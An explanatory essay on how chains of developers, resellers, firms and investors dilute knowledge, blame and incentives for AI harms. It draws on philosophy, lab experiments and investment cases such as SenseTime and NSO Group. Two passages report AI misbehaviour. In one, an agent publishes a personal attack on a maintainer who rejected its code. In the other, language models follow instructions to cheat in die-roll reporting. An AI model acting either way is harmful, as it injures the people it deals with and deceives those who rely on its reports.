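# How chains of intermediaries dilute responsibility for AI harms, and what tracing them requires

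## Chains of intermediaries, and why responsibility is hard to place in them

An intermediary is an organisation that receives money, access or a model from one party and passes it on to another. Much of the artificial intelligence now in use reaches people through intermediaries, and so does much of the money that pays for it. Each hand-off is a link in a chain. Parties nearer the original source are upstream, and parties nearer the final use are downstream. The end user is whoever finally uses the money, access or model, and the end use is what they do with it. When an end use harms someone, anyone trying to find out who is responsible has to work through the chain, and often no single party can describe all of it.

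In an invented example, a developer trains a general-purpose language model, and a cloud marketplace sells access to it. A software firm buys access and builds a tool that scores housing benefit applications by how likely they are to be fraudulent. A city's benefits agency licenses the tool. A tenant who filed her papers in translation gets a high score, the agency stops her payments, and she loses her flat.

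The developer knows from its own tests that the model handles translated official documents badly. It sees heavy traffic from the marketplace but has never heard of the agency. The marketplace has the software firm's billing details and a count of its requests. The firm knows what instructions it gives the model and knows the agency as a customer, but it never saw the developer's test results and did not think to run its own tests. The agency knows its tenants and knows that its caseworkers rarely overrule a score, but nobody there could say which model produces the scores, and the tenant has only a letter.

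*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the same scattering of knowledge in general terms and gives three reasons why a warning may never reach the user. An upstream firm may keep what it knows confidential for commercial reasons, it may not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk may exist only in the combination of several firms' work. In the invented chain, the developer knew about the problem and kept quiet. If the trouble had instead come from how the firm's scoring rule treated the model's uncertain readings, nobody would have had a warning to pass on.

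*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) mentions proctoring software that repackages Amazon's facial recognition and is sold to universities to watch students during exams. If a recognition service performs poorly on some groups of people, every product built on it inherits the weakness, and buyers may find out only when something visibly goes wrong.

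Tracking follows a thing forward along the chain to its use, as the developer would to learn where its model ends up. Tracing works back from a harm to the parties that contributed, as the tenant's lawyer must. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct every link between a source and an end use from records that someone can check. Records matter because the harm often reveals little about its origin. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that a model's output is a sample from a range of likely answers and that different sources can produce the same one, so an output alone may not identify the model behind it. They also find that firms often build on one another's systems with little documentation of the dependencies.

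Attempts to trace responsibility can stall quickly, as an incident in open-source software shows. OpenClaw is a free framework for building AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) describes how an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular Python library. After a maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. The parties behind the agent were the framework's developers, the companies supplying models, the plugin developers, the hosting platforms and an individual operator. For more than a week nobody could identify the operator, and the only party in plain view was the agent, which cannot be sued.

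### Three senses of responsibility

People who ask who was responsible for the tenant's eviction may be asking any of three things: who caused it, who deserves blame for it, or who must answer for it in law. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, separate these senses, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, and set out conditions for each. (They also keep a place for the duties that come with a role, such as an engineer's duty to test.)

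Causing a harm is the easiest requirement to meet. On the test they adopt, a party is a cause if its conduct was a necessary element in some set of conditions that was enough to bring about the harm. It need not be the only cause or the main one. The developer, the marketplace, the firm and the agency all meet this test.

A party is to blame only if it also could have acted otherwise, could have foreseen what would follow, and fell short of a moral duty or of the care that others could expect of it. The four parties differ on these conditions. The developer held back a test result, the firm skipped an obvious check, and the agency let scores stand without reading them, but the marketplace may have had no way of foreseeing any of this.

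Legal liability depends on the rules a court applies, and it can differ from blame. An employer may have to pay for an employee's wrong without having done anything wrong itself. A blameworthy party may also escape liability, because duties under a contract normally bind only the parties to it, and the tenant signed no contract with the developer, the marketplace or the software firm.

Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary but not sufficient for either blame or liability. A perfect trace of the tenant's case would therefore establish who took part, but not what each party knew, could have done or owed her. They also warn that sanctions tend to fall on the person nearest the harm. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver was held criminally liable. She had been negligent, but investigators had also documented engineering failures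 at Uber, and prosecutors did not charge the company.

### Many hands

The difficulty is older than AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Dennis Thompson (1980) described "the problem of many hands" in government: so many officials contribute in so many ways to a decision that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility for it to any one of them. Thompson proposed that we still ask of each person whether they helped cause the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He thought that placing all the responsibility on whoever is at the top, or spreading it over the whole group, distorts the idea of moral responsibility.

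Several familiar excuses are weak. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, considers the official who pleads that someone else would have done the same thing. In a large organisation that is often true, but if the plea excuses one official it excuses each of the others in turn, and then nobody is responsible. A marketplace that sells access to a careless customer could likewise plead that a rival would have made the sale, and that should not excuse it either. Ignorance excuses only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can be responsible for a crew's mistake without having foreseen that particular mistake, so long as mistakes of that kind were probable and a competent executive would have known it. By that standard, the fact that nobody told the software firm about translated documents does little to excuse it.

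Thompson concedes that this has limits. After an oil spill or a banking collapse, one can find everyone who erred, give each a fair share of the blame, and still have shares that add up to less than the damage. Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart include something close to this shortfall in their definition of the problem of many hands. According to a review of *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they think the problem arises only when one can reasonably hold the collective responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any individual responsible for it.

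The difference between the two definitions matters for tracing AI harms. Better records can reveal who was at fault, but there is no culprit to find when every party acted reasonably and the harm came from the combination of their actions.

Thompson had in mind people inside an organisation. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software, noting that teams write it and often use components from elsewhere. Cobbe and colleagues argue that the hands are now organisations, joined by contracts and flows of data. A product built on AI now commonly calls on services that other companies run on their own machines. It sends them data and gets results back, while each company keeps control of its own part. The companies need not share a purpose or even know of one another, and the chain may differ from one run to the next. For example, a service that detects a face in a video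 can trigger a second company's service to identify the person and a third to log the sighting.

This is a harder problem than Thompson's because a supply chain typically has no one in overall control, whereas a company or ministry has somebody at the top who can order everyone else to open their files. Thompson's answer to the leftover responsibility is to appoint independent, well-informed overseers who answer for the way the organisation works, though Thompson admits that this creates more hands. Nobody in a chain of separate firms has the authority to appoint overseers for the rest, so the appointment would have to come from outside, by law or by agreement.

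AI professionals describe responsibility being diluted both within organisations and between them. In interviews with 27 of them, Nguyen and colleagues coded 23 passages about the first problem and 24 about the second. These counts show how readily people raised the subject, but are weak evidence of how often it happens. On the researchers' account, every boundary between organisations adds trade secrets and gaps in documentation, and gives each party someone else to blame; one engineer they interviewed was reminded of Boeing blaming a supplier. They also argue that some arrangements make accountability unachievable, however hard anyone tries, until the arrangement itself changes. That is a strong claim to base on a literature review, a set of interviews and one worked case, but if it is even partly right, asking each firm to try harder will not be enough.

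### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a chain beyond which a party can no longer see who is involved or what they do. A party generally knows whom it deals with directly and may know whom those parties deal with in turn, but it may know nothing beyond that second step.

A party in the chain can know who the others are without knowing what they do. The software firm in the invented chain sits in the middle and can perhaps name every other party, but it does not know what the developer's tests found or how the caseworkers treat its scores. If a reseller stood between the firm and the marketplace, the firm might not even know who the developer is.

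The horizon undermines the usual remedy of requiring someone to assess the risks in advance. A proper assessment requires knowing how a system was made and how people will use it, and in many cases no party knows enough about both. Record-keeping is also harder, since a firm that cannot tell who might one day ask it for an account cannot tell what to keep. Legal rights to information are limited for the same reason. European data protection law entitles people to learn who has received their personal data, but a company that does not know the recipients' identities may give only the categories of recipient. Checks on customers would extend the horizon, but only by a step or two, Cobbe and colleagues estimate. In 2023 they found that AI services typically made few checks, if any, on who their customers were or what they intended.

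If the parties cannot see the chain from inside, perhaps an outsider can piece it together. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt in this literature. The researchers started from 36 model developers and searched the web for reports of partnerships, deals and investments in each month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract every relationship between two parties from over 13,000 documents, mainly news articles, press releases and company blogs. The resulting network contains about 9,700 organisations and other actors. A stricter filter, which among other things drops actors that seldom appear, leaves 4,520 actors and about 37,000 relationships, where a relationship that recurs in a later month is counted again. When the researchers checked 50 extracted relationships by hand, 45 were right in every field,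 one had an error, and the sources for the other four could no longer be checked.

The map traces some chains past the first link. One entry shows ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, using OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. But the map relies on public documents. Cen and colleagues say that these omit private deals, and that their coverage is densest around the large developers where the search began. About four in five of the relationships appear in only one document, so many would be missing from the map if a single reporter or press office had kept silent.

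These gaps make harms harder to trace because end use happens far downstream, among small firms and local offices whose purchases seldom make the news. A tie between two organisations also records only that one supplied the other, not what the buyer did next. Even a complete map of the invented chain would show that the agency had licensed the tool but would contain nothing about the tenant.

### What passes along the chain

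Four kinds of chain matter most here. Investors put capital into AI companies through funds that invest in other funds. Donors give grants to projects through the agencies that carry them out. Users get access to models through resellers. Developers pass model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, to other developers, who may train them further and pass them on again.

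Capital is the hardest to follow, because money is interchangeable. Entries in Cen and colleagues' data show that Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, that G42 is a founding partner of the investment firm MGX, and that MGX invested in OpenAI. Every link is on the public record, but once the money enters a common pool, it may be impossible to say whether any of Microsoft's dollars reached OpenAI by that route. Grants are easier to follow because donors usually attach a purpose and ask for reports, so an investigator can at least compare what was promised with the result.

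Access works differently because the model stays on its provider's machines, which receive every request. Cobbe and colleagues note that providers reserve the right to change or withdraw a service at will. A provider that learns of a harm can therefore cut off service, if it can tell which customer to cut off. If it sees only a marketplace's or reseller's account, it may have to cut off everyone who uses that account or no one.

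A model's weights are a file, so anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines and pass on copies without further contact with the developer. The developer can withdraw the licence, but the copies will still work.

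## How added links weaken knowledge, blame and incentives

When money, access or a model passes through one more organisation, the original provider may know less about the end use, receive less blame for what happens, and have less reason to pay for checks. These effects don't always occur together. For example, a developer can know exactly what a customer is doing and still escape blame. It can also find checking too expensive even when it faces all the blame.

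### Knowledge

Suppose that each link in a chain passes on a usable account of the end use with probability *v*, and that one link's success or failure has no bearing on any other's. The account reaches the source only if every link works, so in a chain of *n* links the source learns the end use with probability vⁿ. If each link works 80% of the time, the chance falls like this:

| Links between source and end user | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
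|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the source learns the end use | 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% | 33% |

In the invented housing chain, three links separate the developer from the benefits agency. If each link passes on word of the agency's use 80% of the time, the developer would learn of it about half the time. The 80% is only an illustration, and real links will differ. When the links have different probabilities, the developer's chance of learning is the product of those probabilities, so it can't exceed the smallest of them. A single reseller that passes on nothing reduces the chance to zero.

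The assumption of independence is doubtful. If firms withhold information for commercial reasons, as Reed and colleagues suspect, those that sign similar contracts will tend to withhold it together. Suppose half of all chains in a market pass everything on, while in the other half each link works 60% of the time. The average link still works 80% of the time, but over five links the source now learns the end use in 54% of cases, up from 33%. In the less reliable half, the source learns it only 8% of the time.

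Asking again also stops helping when the cause of failure persists. If failures in a five-link chain were independent from year to year, a source that asked every year for five years would have an 86% chance of getting at least one answer, but it would get none if the same confidentiality clause blocked the answer every year.

A source is more likely to receive the account if it can skip links. In a five-link chain, if the source may question the last intermediary directly, the account has to cross only two links, which raises the chance from 33% to 64%. If the source can question the end user, the chance is 80%.

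*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) reports interviews with 27 people who build AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviews suggest why so much knowledge gets lost along the supply chain. One interviewee, who studied how customers used a machine learning framework, knew the current clients and was satisfied that none did harm, but expected to lose track once the framework went public and had perhaps 10,000 clients. Another had built a system on a customer's own site and could not find out what the customer did with it after the prototype. Knowledge of earlier steps was missing too, as with a student who was building software to detect cancer but did not know how X-ray machines produced the images in the dataset. The researchers recruited some interviewees through their own contacts, so the interviews are better evidence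 of how knowledge gets lost than of how often.

### Blame

In laboratory games everyone can see who did what, so a drop in blame cannot come from missing knowledge. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, ran seven versions of such a game with 920 students in Zurich. Each group of four had a chooser, a deputy and two receivers, with 20 points to divide among them. The chooser could pick a fair split of five points each, or an unfair one that gave the chooser and deputy nine each and the receivers one each. In most versions the chooser could also hand the decision to the deputy, who would gain just as much from the unfair split. In the versions with punishment, one of the receivers could then spend a point to take away up to seven points from the other players.

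In the main version, choosers who picked the unfair split themselves lost 4.27 points on average. When they delegated and the deputy picked it, they lost only 1.31 and the deputy lost 3.96. Only 17% of choosers delegated when receivers could not punish, compared with 56% when they could. With punishment possible, delegating left choosers with more points on average than choosing either split themselves. In a ten-round version, receivers did not grow harsher towards delegators, and the share of choosers who delegated rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second.

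Receivers may have spared the chooser only because they could punish a deputy instead. Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, tested a game in which the intermediary could not be punished. The owner of a right to split $10 with a poorer player could sell that right to an intermediary, and an onlooker could then cut only the owner's earnings. The 64 participants took an average of $5.22 from an owner who kept all $10 and $4.30 from one who sold the right for $10, although the poorer player got nothing either way. Selling the right thus reduced punishment by less than a fifth, compared with a reduction of more than two thirds from using a deputy in Zurich.

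A Zurich version in which the chooser could delegate only to a die gave an intermediate result. Choosers lost 4.64 points for an unfair decision of their own and 2.98 for an unfair roll. Much of the relief therefore seems to come from having another person to blame, though the games differ in other ways too. The effect of an intermediary also depends on how the choice is framed. When Coffman presented it as letting the intermediary take money from the poorer player, involving an intermediary made no reliable difference.

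Delegation can also leave the person at the end worse off. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which people repeatedly either decided how much to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Bartling and Fischbacher attribute this to both sides feeling less responsible, the agent because they feel like someone carrying out orders.

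Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020), people could choose whether to delegate, and those who kept the decision gave less than the agents did, presumably because selfish people preferred to decide for themselves. In *Shifting blame?* (Garofalo and Rott), a spokesperson announced unfair decisions, and recipients punished both the spokesperson and the decision maker more, so an intermediary who only delivers bad news may not protect the decision maker from blame.

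Delegating to a machine can also lead people to cheat more, especially when they don't have to say exactly what they want it to do. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 people to report ten die rolls, with higher reports earning more money. Among those who reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Others had to leave the reporting to a simple program. About 75% of them were honest when they had to specify which number to report for each roll, and about half when they chose example data to train the program. When they only had to set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, about 15% were honest. That last figure overstates the dishonesty because six of the dial's seven settings counted as cheating, but the main results held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls.

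In later experiments, people wrote plain-language instructions for human agents or language models. When told to cheat fully, human agents complied roughly 25% to 40% of the time, even though obeying paid better, while the models complied roughly 60% to 95% of the time. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are long out of date, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but the dial result does not depend on these figures.

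Each of these experiments adds a single link, so none shows whether a third or fourth would weaken blame further. Widder and Nafus interviewed people along more of the chain and found some at each level who placed responsibility elsewhere. One interviewee near the top compared the work to making equipment that makes pipe. If a buyer used it to make gun barrels, in this interviewee's view, the equipment's maker had not made the gun and had no way to stop the harm. An engineer in the middle, who built translation demos from an open-source framework, did not take full responsibility for the framework and thought that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Near the bottom, a technical lead at a firm selling virtual reality software to defence clients was glad that programme managers stood between the engineers and the users.

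Widder and Nafus took these remarks as descriptions of how the work is organised, not as excuses. Most of the engineers accepted that harm could happen, but they always saw dealing with it as someone else's job. Widder (2023), in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*, compares this with Nike, which at first denied responsibility for the sweatshops making its shoes on the grounds that a subcontractor ran them.

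### Incentives

In the Zurich game, players earned more by delegating, and they delegated more as they gained experience. Firms face a similar calculation when they decide how much to spend on checks. Suppose the invented scoring tool could wrongly cut off hundreds of tenants, at a total loss of $10 million. The software firm can choose one of three checks or do nothing. The last three columns show the cost of each check plus the loss the firm should then expect to bear. Bold marks the firm's cheapest choice.

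| Check | Cost | Chance of harm | Firm bears the whole loss | Firm bears a quarter | Firm owes it all but owns $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 5% | $500,000 | $125,000 | **$25,000** |
| Read a sample of scores | $20,000 | 3% | $320,000 | **$95,000** | $35,000 |
| Test on translated papers | $60,000 | 2% | **$260,000** | $110,000 | $70,000 |
| Hire an outside auditor | $120,000 | 1.5% | $270,000 | $157,500 | $127,500 |

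A firm that bears the whole loss runs the test, which is also the best choice for the group as a whole. A firm that bears a quarter of the loss only reads a sample, because the test would cost it another $40,000 and cut its own expected loss by only $25,000, even though it would cut the total expected loss by $100,000. If the developer, the marketplace and the agency also bear a quarter each and face the same sums, none of them runs the test either. All four would come out ahead by sharing the cost of one test, at $15,000 each, but they would have to agree to do so, and they may not know of one another.

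The last column shows what legal economists call the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by Steven Shavell. A firm cannot pay more than it owns, so it ignores any possible damages above that amount. With $500,000 to lose, this firm does best by checking nothing. Doubling the damages to $20 million would not change any figure in its column. Reading a sample would be worth the cost only if the firm had more than $1 million at stake, and the test only if it had more than $4 million.

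Larger firms can exploit this by leaving the riskiest dealings to a small intermediary, unless joint liability lets the victim claim the whole loss from any firm involved.

Checks can also drive away business. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees did not want to raise ethics with every customer because the company was already losing plenty. Concern for reputation creates the opposite incentive. Another interviewee's company cancelled a contract after news reports about how the customer was using its software, and the interviewee attributed this to the effect of bad publicity on profits. That incentive works only where someone can connect the company with the harm, so it weakens as knowledge does.

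### Whether responsibility is diluted

Sharing responsibility among more parties can reduce the compensation each owes without reducing the blame each deserves. The tenant's loss has a certain size, so whatever one party pays, the others need not. Punishment in the Zurich game was partly limited in the same way, because the receiver had only seven points to hand out. But blame has no fixed total, so if the developer hides a test result and the software firm skips an obvious check, the firm's fault does not reduce the developer's. Reed and colleagues reason similarly about regulation when they propose duties for upstream firms while leaving the regulated user of an AI system primarily responsible.

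In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern offer a measure of responsibility in which the parties' shares need not add up to one. A party's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on what that party did. Anything that did not cause the outcome scores zero. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five voters would have to switch sides before any other voter's choice could decide the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six votes for the candidate is already decisive, so k is zero and all six voters have a degree of 1.

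Now suppose the tenant would have kept her flat if the developer had disclosed its test result, or if the software firm had run its own test, or if a caseworker had read her file. Each failure was necessary for the harm, so each has a degree of 1. A fourth organisation that could also have prevented the harm would also have a degree of 1 and would not lower the others' degrees.

On this measure, duplication dilutes responsibility, but a longer chain does not. If the agency stopped payments whenever either of two tools flagged a claim, and both flagged hers, each tool's degree of responsibility would be 1/2, because her payments would have continued only if neither tool had flagged her claim.

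Chockler and Halpern define a party's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility it should have expected before acting, given what it believed. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman who had the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

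Lost knowledge can therefore lower blame. A developer that thinks a harmful use very unlikely gets a low degree of blame, and not asking about uses helps keep it low. Chockler and Halpern note that one can also calculate blame from what a party ought to have known, which parallels Thompson's point that negligent ignorance is no excuse.

The measure leaves out intentions and the alternatives a party had, as Chockler and Halpern say, so it cannot settle moral questions by itself. The tenant would also get a degree of 1 if filing her papers in English would have saved her, though nobody would call her morally responsible.

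The result can also depend on how the analyst describes the case. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Her degree of responsibility is 1 if the analyst may imagine Billy's rock missing, and 1/2 if Billy never misses. The same dispute can arise when a marketplace argues that a rival was ready to make the same sale. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined account of causation that considers which events are normal, because people do so when they judge causes.

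Evidence on how people judge responsibility is mixed. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments with a group counting game, in which Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted people's judgments better than two rival models. Bartling and Fischbacher used a measure that, unlike Chockler and Halpern's, divides a fixed total. It gives each player a share according to how much that player's move raised the chance of the unfair split, and it explained punishment better than measures based on inequality or intentions.

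Oddly, however, their measure would assign the chooser almost no responsibility for delegating, which most choosers did. About 39% of groups in the main version ended with the unfair split, as did about 40% of those in which the chooser delegated, so by those figures delegating hardly changed the odds. The receivers still took 1.31 points from the chooser.

### When an intermediary helps

Adding a link would often change the existing ones, which the vⁿ calculation doesn't account for. A developer that sells directly to 10,000 small customers might find out how 10% of them use its system. A firm that deals only with housing agencies might know how 80% of its customers use the system and report 80% of those uses to the developer. The developer would then have a 64% chance of learning the end use through two links, compared with 10% through one. Adding a link improves the developer's knowledge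 whenever the product of the new probabilities exceeds the old probability.

A specialist can also afford checks that its customers cannot. If the software firm serves 30 agencies, a $60,000 test costs $2,000 per agency. The firm has more to lose than any one agency, because a scandal at one could lead the other 29 to leave.

A human intermediary can also refuse, as most of the human agents did when Köbis and colleagues passed them instructions to cheat. General reminders about honesty reduced the models' cheating less than an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions. Writing such a ban requires knowing the task, and an intermediary close to the end use is more likely to know it than the developer.

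An interviewee told Widder and Nafus that a client had asked her team for what it called object tracking. When she went through the training footage, she saw garment workers on shifts from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the system would mark them as idle when they took a break. Her team let the project slide until the client went away. Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only person on the team who had looked at the footage.

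This kind of goodwill is unreliable. In an experiment by Szymczak (2026), agents on a flat wage chose how hard to work and how much to give to, or take from, a third party. On average they took from the third party, and agents with a more generous disposition gave no more than the rest. The contract terms still influenced what the agents did, although nobody could enforce them. An upstream party that wants an intermediary to look out for people further down the chain therefore has some reason to write that into the contract, even if it cannot check compliance.

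## Investing in AI through funds of funds

A fund of funds invests in other funds rather than directly in companies. Pension funds and university endowments use funds of funds to spread money across more managers than their own staff could pick and follow.

Suppose a teachers' pension fund invests in a fund of funds, which invests in a venture fund, which buys shares in a company that sells facial recognition to a police force. The pension fund is a limited partner in the fund of funds, and the fund of funds is a limited partner in the venture fund. A limited partner cannot lose more than it put in, and it leaves the choice of investments to a manager, called the general partner. So neither the pension fund nor the fund of funds chooses the company. The venture fund does, but it may leave the choice of customers to the company's sales staff.

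### What a limited partner signs

The pension fund commits a sum of money, which the manager calls for in instalments over the next few years as investments are found. At signing, the pension fund has a description of the manager's strategy, a list of prohibited investments, and the manager's past results, but no list of companies, because nobody has chosen them yet. In a fund of funds, it may not have a full list of venture funds either.

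Information passes back up through the same parties and loses detail on the way. The company tells the venture fund about its sales and perhaps its biggest customers. The venture fund sends its limited partners regular accounts, which usually name the companies it holds and put a value on each. The fund of funds then condenses the accounts of all its venture funds into one report. These documents are meant to value the investments, so a customer tends to appear in them only if it affects the price, and a police contract worth 2% of a company's sales probably won't appear.

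An investor with particular worries can ask for a side letter, a separate agreement with the manager that adds to the fund's standard terms. It might ban the manager from using the investor's money in certain industries, entitle the investor to extra reports, or let the investor opt out of a single investment. When an investor opts out, the manager generally collects the missing money from the other investors, so the company still gets the full amount. The right to opt out is of little use without advance notice, which investors may not get when, as some funds do, the fund buys a company with a bank loan and calls for their money months later.

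A fund of funds adds a further difficulty because the pension fund has no contract with the venture funds. Its side letter binds only the manager of the fund of funds. An exclusion would reach the venture funds only through a flow-down clause, a contract term that obliges each party to impose the same duty on the next. The manager would have to get that term from every venture fund it invests in, and the most sought-after ones can refuse and take someone else's money.

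### How $100 million becomes $200,000

Say the pension fund commits $100 million to a fund of funds with $1 billion. The fund of funds divides its money equally among 20 venture funds of $500 million each, and each venture fund divides its money equally among 25 companies. One of these companies, worth $1 billion, sells the facial recognition. Leaving out fees, the pension fund's money shrinks like this:

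| Investment | Amount | Share it buys | Pension fund's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension fund into fund of funds | $100 million | 10% | $100 million |
| Fund of funds into venture fund | $50 million | 10% | $5 million |
| Venture fund into company | $20 million | 2% | $200,000 |

The pension fund indirectly owns 0.02% of the company. If no two venture funds invest in the same company, it also has $200,000 in each of 499 others.

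If a scandal destroyed the company, the pension fund would lose $200,000. Spending $10,000 to find out who the company's customers are would therefore make financial sense only if it cut the chance of that loss by at least five percentage points. For the fund of funds, which has $2 million in the company, a cut of half a point would be enough, and for the venture fund, which has $20 million at stake, a twentieth of a point would be. The venture fund, which is closest to the company, therefore has the strongest financial reason to investigate, but it also gains the most if the company sells to anybody who will pay. Looking into all 500 companies would cost the pension fund $5 million, or 5% of its commitment. These calculations include only investors' losses, so they count harm to the people the police are watching only if it turns into a scandal.

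The small stake weakens the pension fund's influence too. The pension fund has a tenth of the votes in the fund of funds and none in the venture fund. It can threaten to stay out of the manager's next fund, which may worry a manager who has to raise money every few years, but the threat does nothing about the companies in the current fund.

This does not make the pension fund's responsibilities proportionately small. Amnesty International's briefing for investors in surveillance companies, *Operating in the Shadows* (2021), notes that the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights apply to limited partners as well as to the firms that manage their money.

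### SenseTime and Megvii

In May 2019 BuzzFeed News traced American money to SenseTime and Megvii, two Chinese companies known for facial recognition. According to TechNode's summary of the investigation, *US Universities And Retirees Are Funding The Technology Behind China’s Surveillance State* (2019), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the Rockefeller Foundation and Alaska's retirement board were limited partners in private equity funds that had invested in the two companies. About a dozen other American institutions, including Princeton, Duke and the Mayo Clinic, had contributed through a Chinese venture capital firm.

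A follow-up, BuzzFeed News' *US Lawmakers Want An Examination Of The US Money Funding Surveillance Tech*, counted six prominent universities and 19 public pension plans or retirement systems that had indirectly invested in at least one of the companies. The reporters used public disclosures and commercial databases of venture deals. They thought the true number was probably higher, because not every limited partner has to publish its investments.

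A single fund could connect many of these investors to the same company. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Silverlake in China* lists 14 public pension funds with stakes in SenseTime through Silver Lake, an American private equity firm that took part in a $620 million funding round in 2018. The pension funds' members included teachers in Texas and public employees in Florida, Ohio and California. Most of these chains were simpler than the invented example, with one fund between the pension plan and the company. If there had also been a fund of funds, the reporters would have had to trace the investments through another set of private accounts.

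Feng and Xue (2020) report in *China's AI unicorns aim to reduce reliance on government surveillance business* that surveillance accounted for 53.8% of AI applications in China in 2019. By Thompson's standard for excusing ignorance, an investor in Chinese computer vision at that time could hardly claim that they could not have foreseen their money supporting police surveillance.

Particular uses of the companies' technology were harder to establish. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department added both companies to its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell them. Megvii said there were "no grounds" for this, according to AVCJ's *VC-backed Chinese AI companies hit by US blacklisting*. It pointed out that Human Rights Watch had withdrawn its claim, made that May, that Megvii's Face++ technology was being used for surveillance in Xinjiang. A limited partner who had relied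 on that claim would have been wrong about this use, though not about where its money went.

The blacklisting also didn't affect earlier investments, since it covered sales to the companies, not ownership of their shares. Feng and Xue found that the blacklisting disrupted the companies' supplies less than many had feared.

### Novalpina and NSO Group

In November 2017, Oregon's investment council recommended putting €200 million of public employees' pension money into the first fund of Novalpina Capital, a London private equity firm (Geen, 2017, *OIC recommends €200m commitment to €1bn Novalpina fund*). This was about a fifth of the planned €1 billion fund, so a small stake cannot explain what happened at Novalpina.

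The fund's stated business was buying medium-sized European companies, but in February 2019 it bought the Israeli company NSO Group in a €1 billion deal, according to Unquote's *Novalpina to lose control of EUR 1bn debut fund*. NSO's Pegasus software lets governments break into phones. The company sells spyware, not AI models, but public money reached it much as it reached SenseTime. Oregon had committed its money more than a year before the purchase. The fund stayed open to new investors until March 2019, so any that joined in the last month could have known it owned NSO.

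On 4 July 2019 Ronald Deibert, director of the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, wrote to the South Yorkshire Pensions Authority in England about its investment in Novalpina. The fund's director replied the next day that the authority had raised such concerns with Novalpina, was "content that the steps being taken by Novalpina are appropriate", and would monitor those steps as it would for any other investment (Graham, 2019, *Letter on Behalf of Citizen Lab to South Yorkshire Pensions Authority*).

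The authority had put the question to the firm whose judgement was in doubt. John Scott-Railton, a Citizen Lab researcher, told CyberScoop that Novalpina and NSO had given civil society groups unsatisfying answers, and he wondered whether pension funds would get clearer ones. Amnesty International found that by 2021, after more than two years, Novalpina had still not kept many of its promises about human rights at NSO, and neither company had published anything that would let an outsider judge whether the rest were working. NSO cited Israeli law and client confidentiality.

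In July 2021 an international group of news organisations reported that governments had used Pegasus on a large scale against journalists, lawyers and activists. That October Amnesty International wrote to four public funds with money in Novalpina. Amnesty's *Annex* lists them as the funds of Oregon, Alaska, South Yorkshire and East Riding.

By then the investors had taken the fund away from Novalpina and given it to a consultancy, Berkeley Research Group. Selsky (2021) reported for the Associated Press, in *Oregon Treasury seeks clarity in controversial investment*, that they did so because of a feud among Novalpina's partners. But in the autumn of 2021 the consultancy reportedly still lacked Israeli clearance to receive sensitive information about NSO, a company in its own portfolio. In December Oregon was still seeking a full account of what Novalpina had done with the fund over the previous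 several years.

Layers of holding companies also stood between the fund and NSO, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Operating from the Shadows*. But the larger obstacle was secrecy about which governments were using Pegasus, and on whom.

### Whether limited partners can act

Oregon's treasury told Selsky that, as a limited partner, it takes no part in how a fund does business once it has invested. Investors often justify this by citing the legal risk that a limited partner that starts directing investments could lose its limited liability and become answerable for the fund's debts. A pension board does run that risk if it orders its manager to buy one company and sell another.

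Most of what a worried investor would want to do, such as asking who a company's customers are or refusing to commit money without an exclusion, falls well short of taking part in control of the fund. Delaware law, which governs many American funds, lists things a limited partner can do without taking part in control, including advising the general partner, sitting on a committee of the fund and voting to remove the general partner. Even a limited partner that does take part in control is liable only to people who dealt with the fund and reasonably believed that the limited partner was a general partner.

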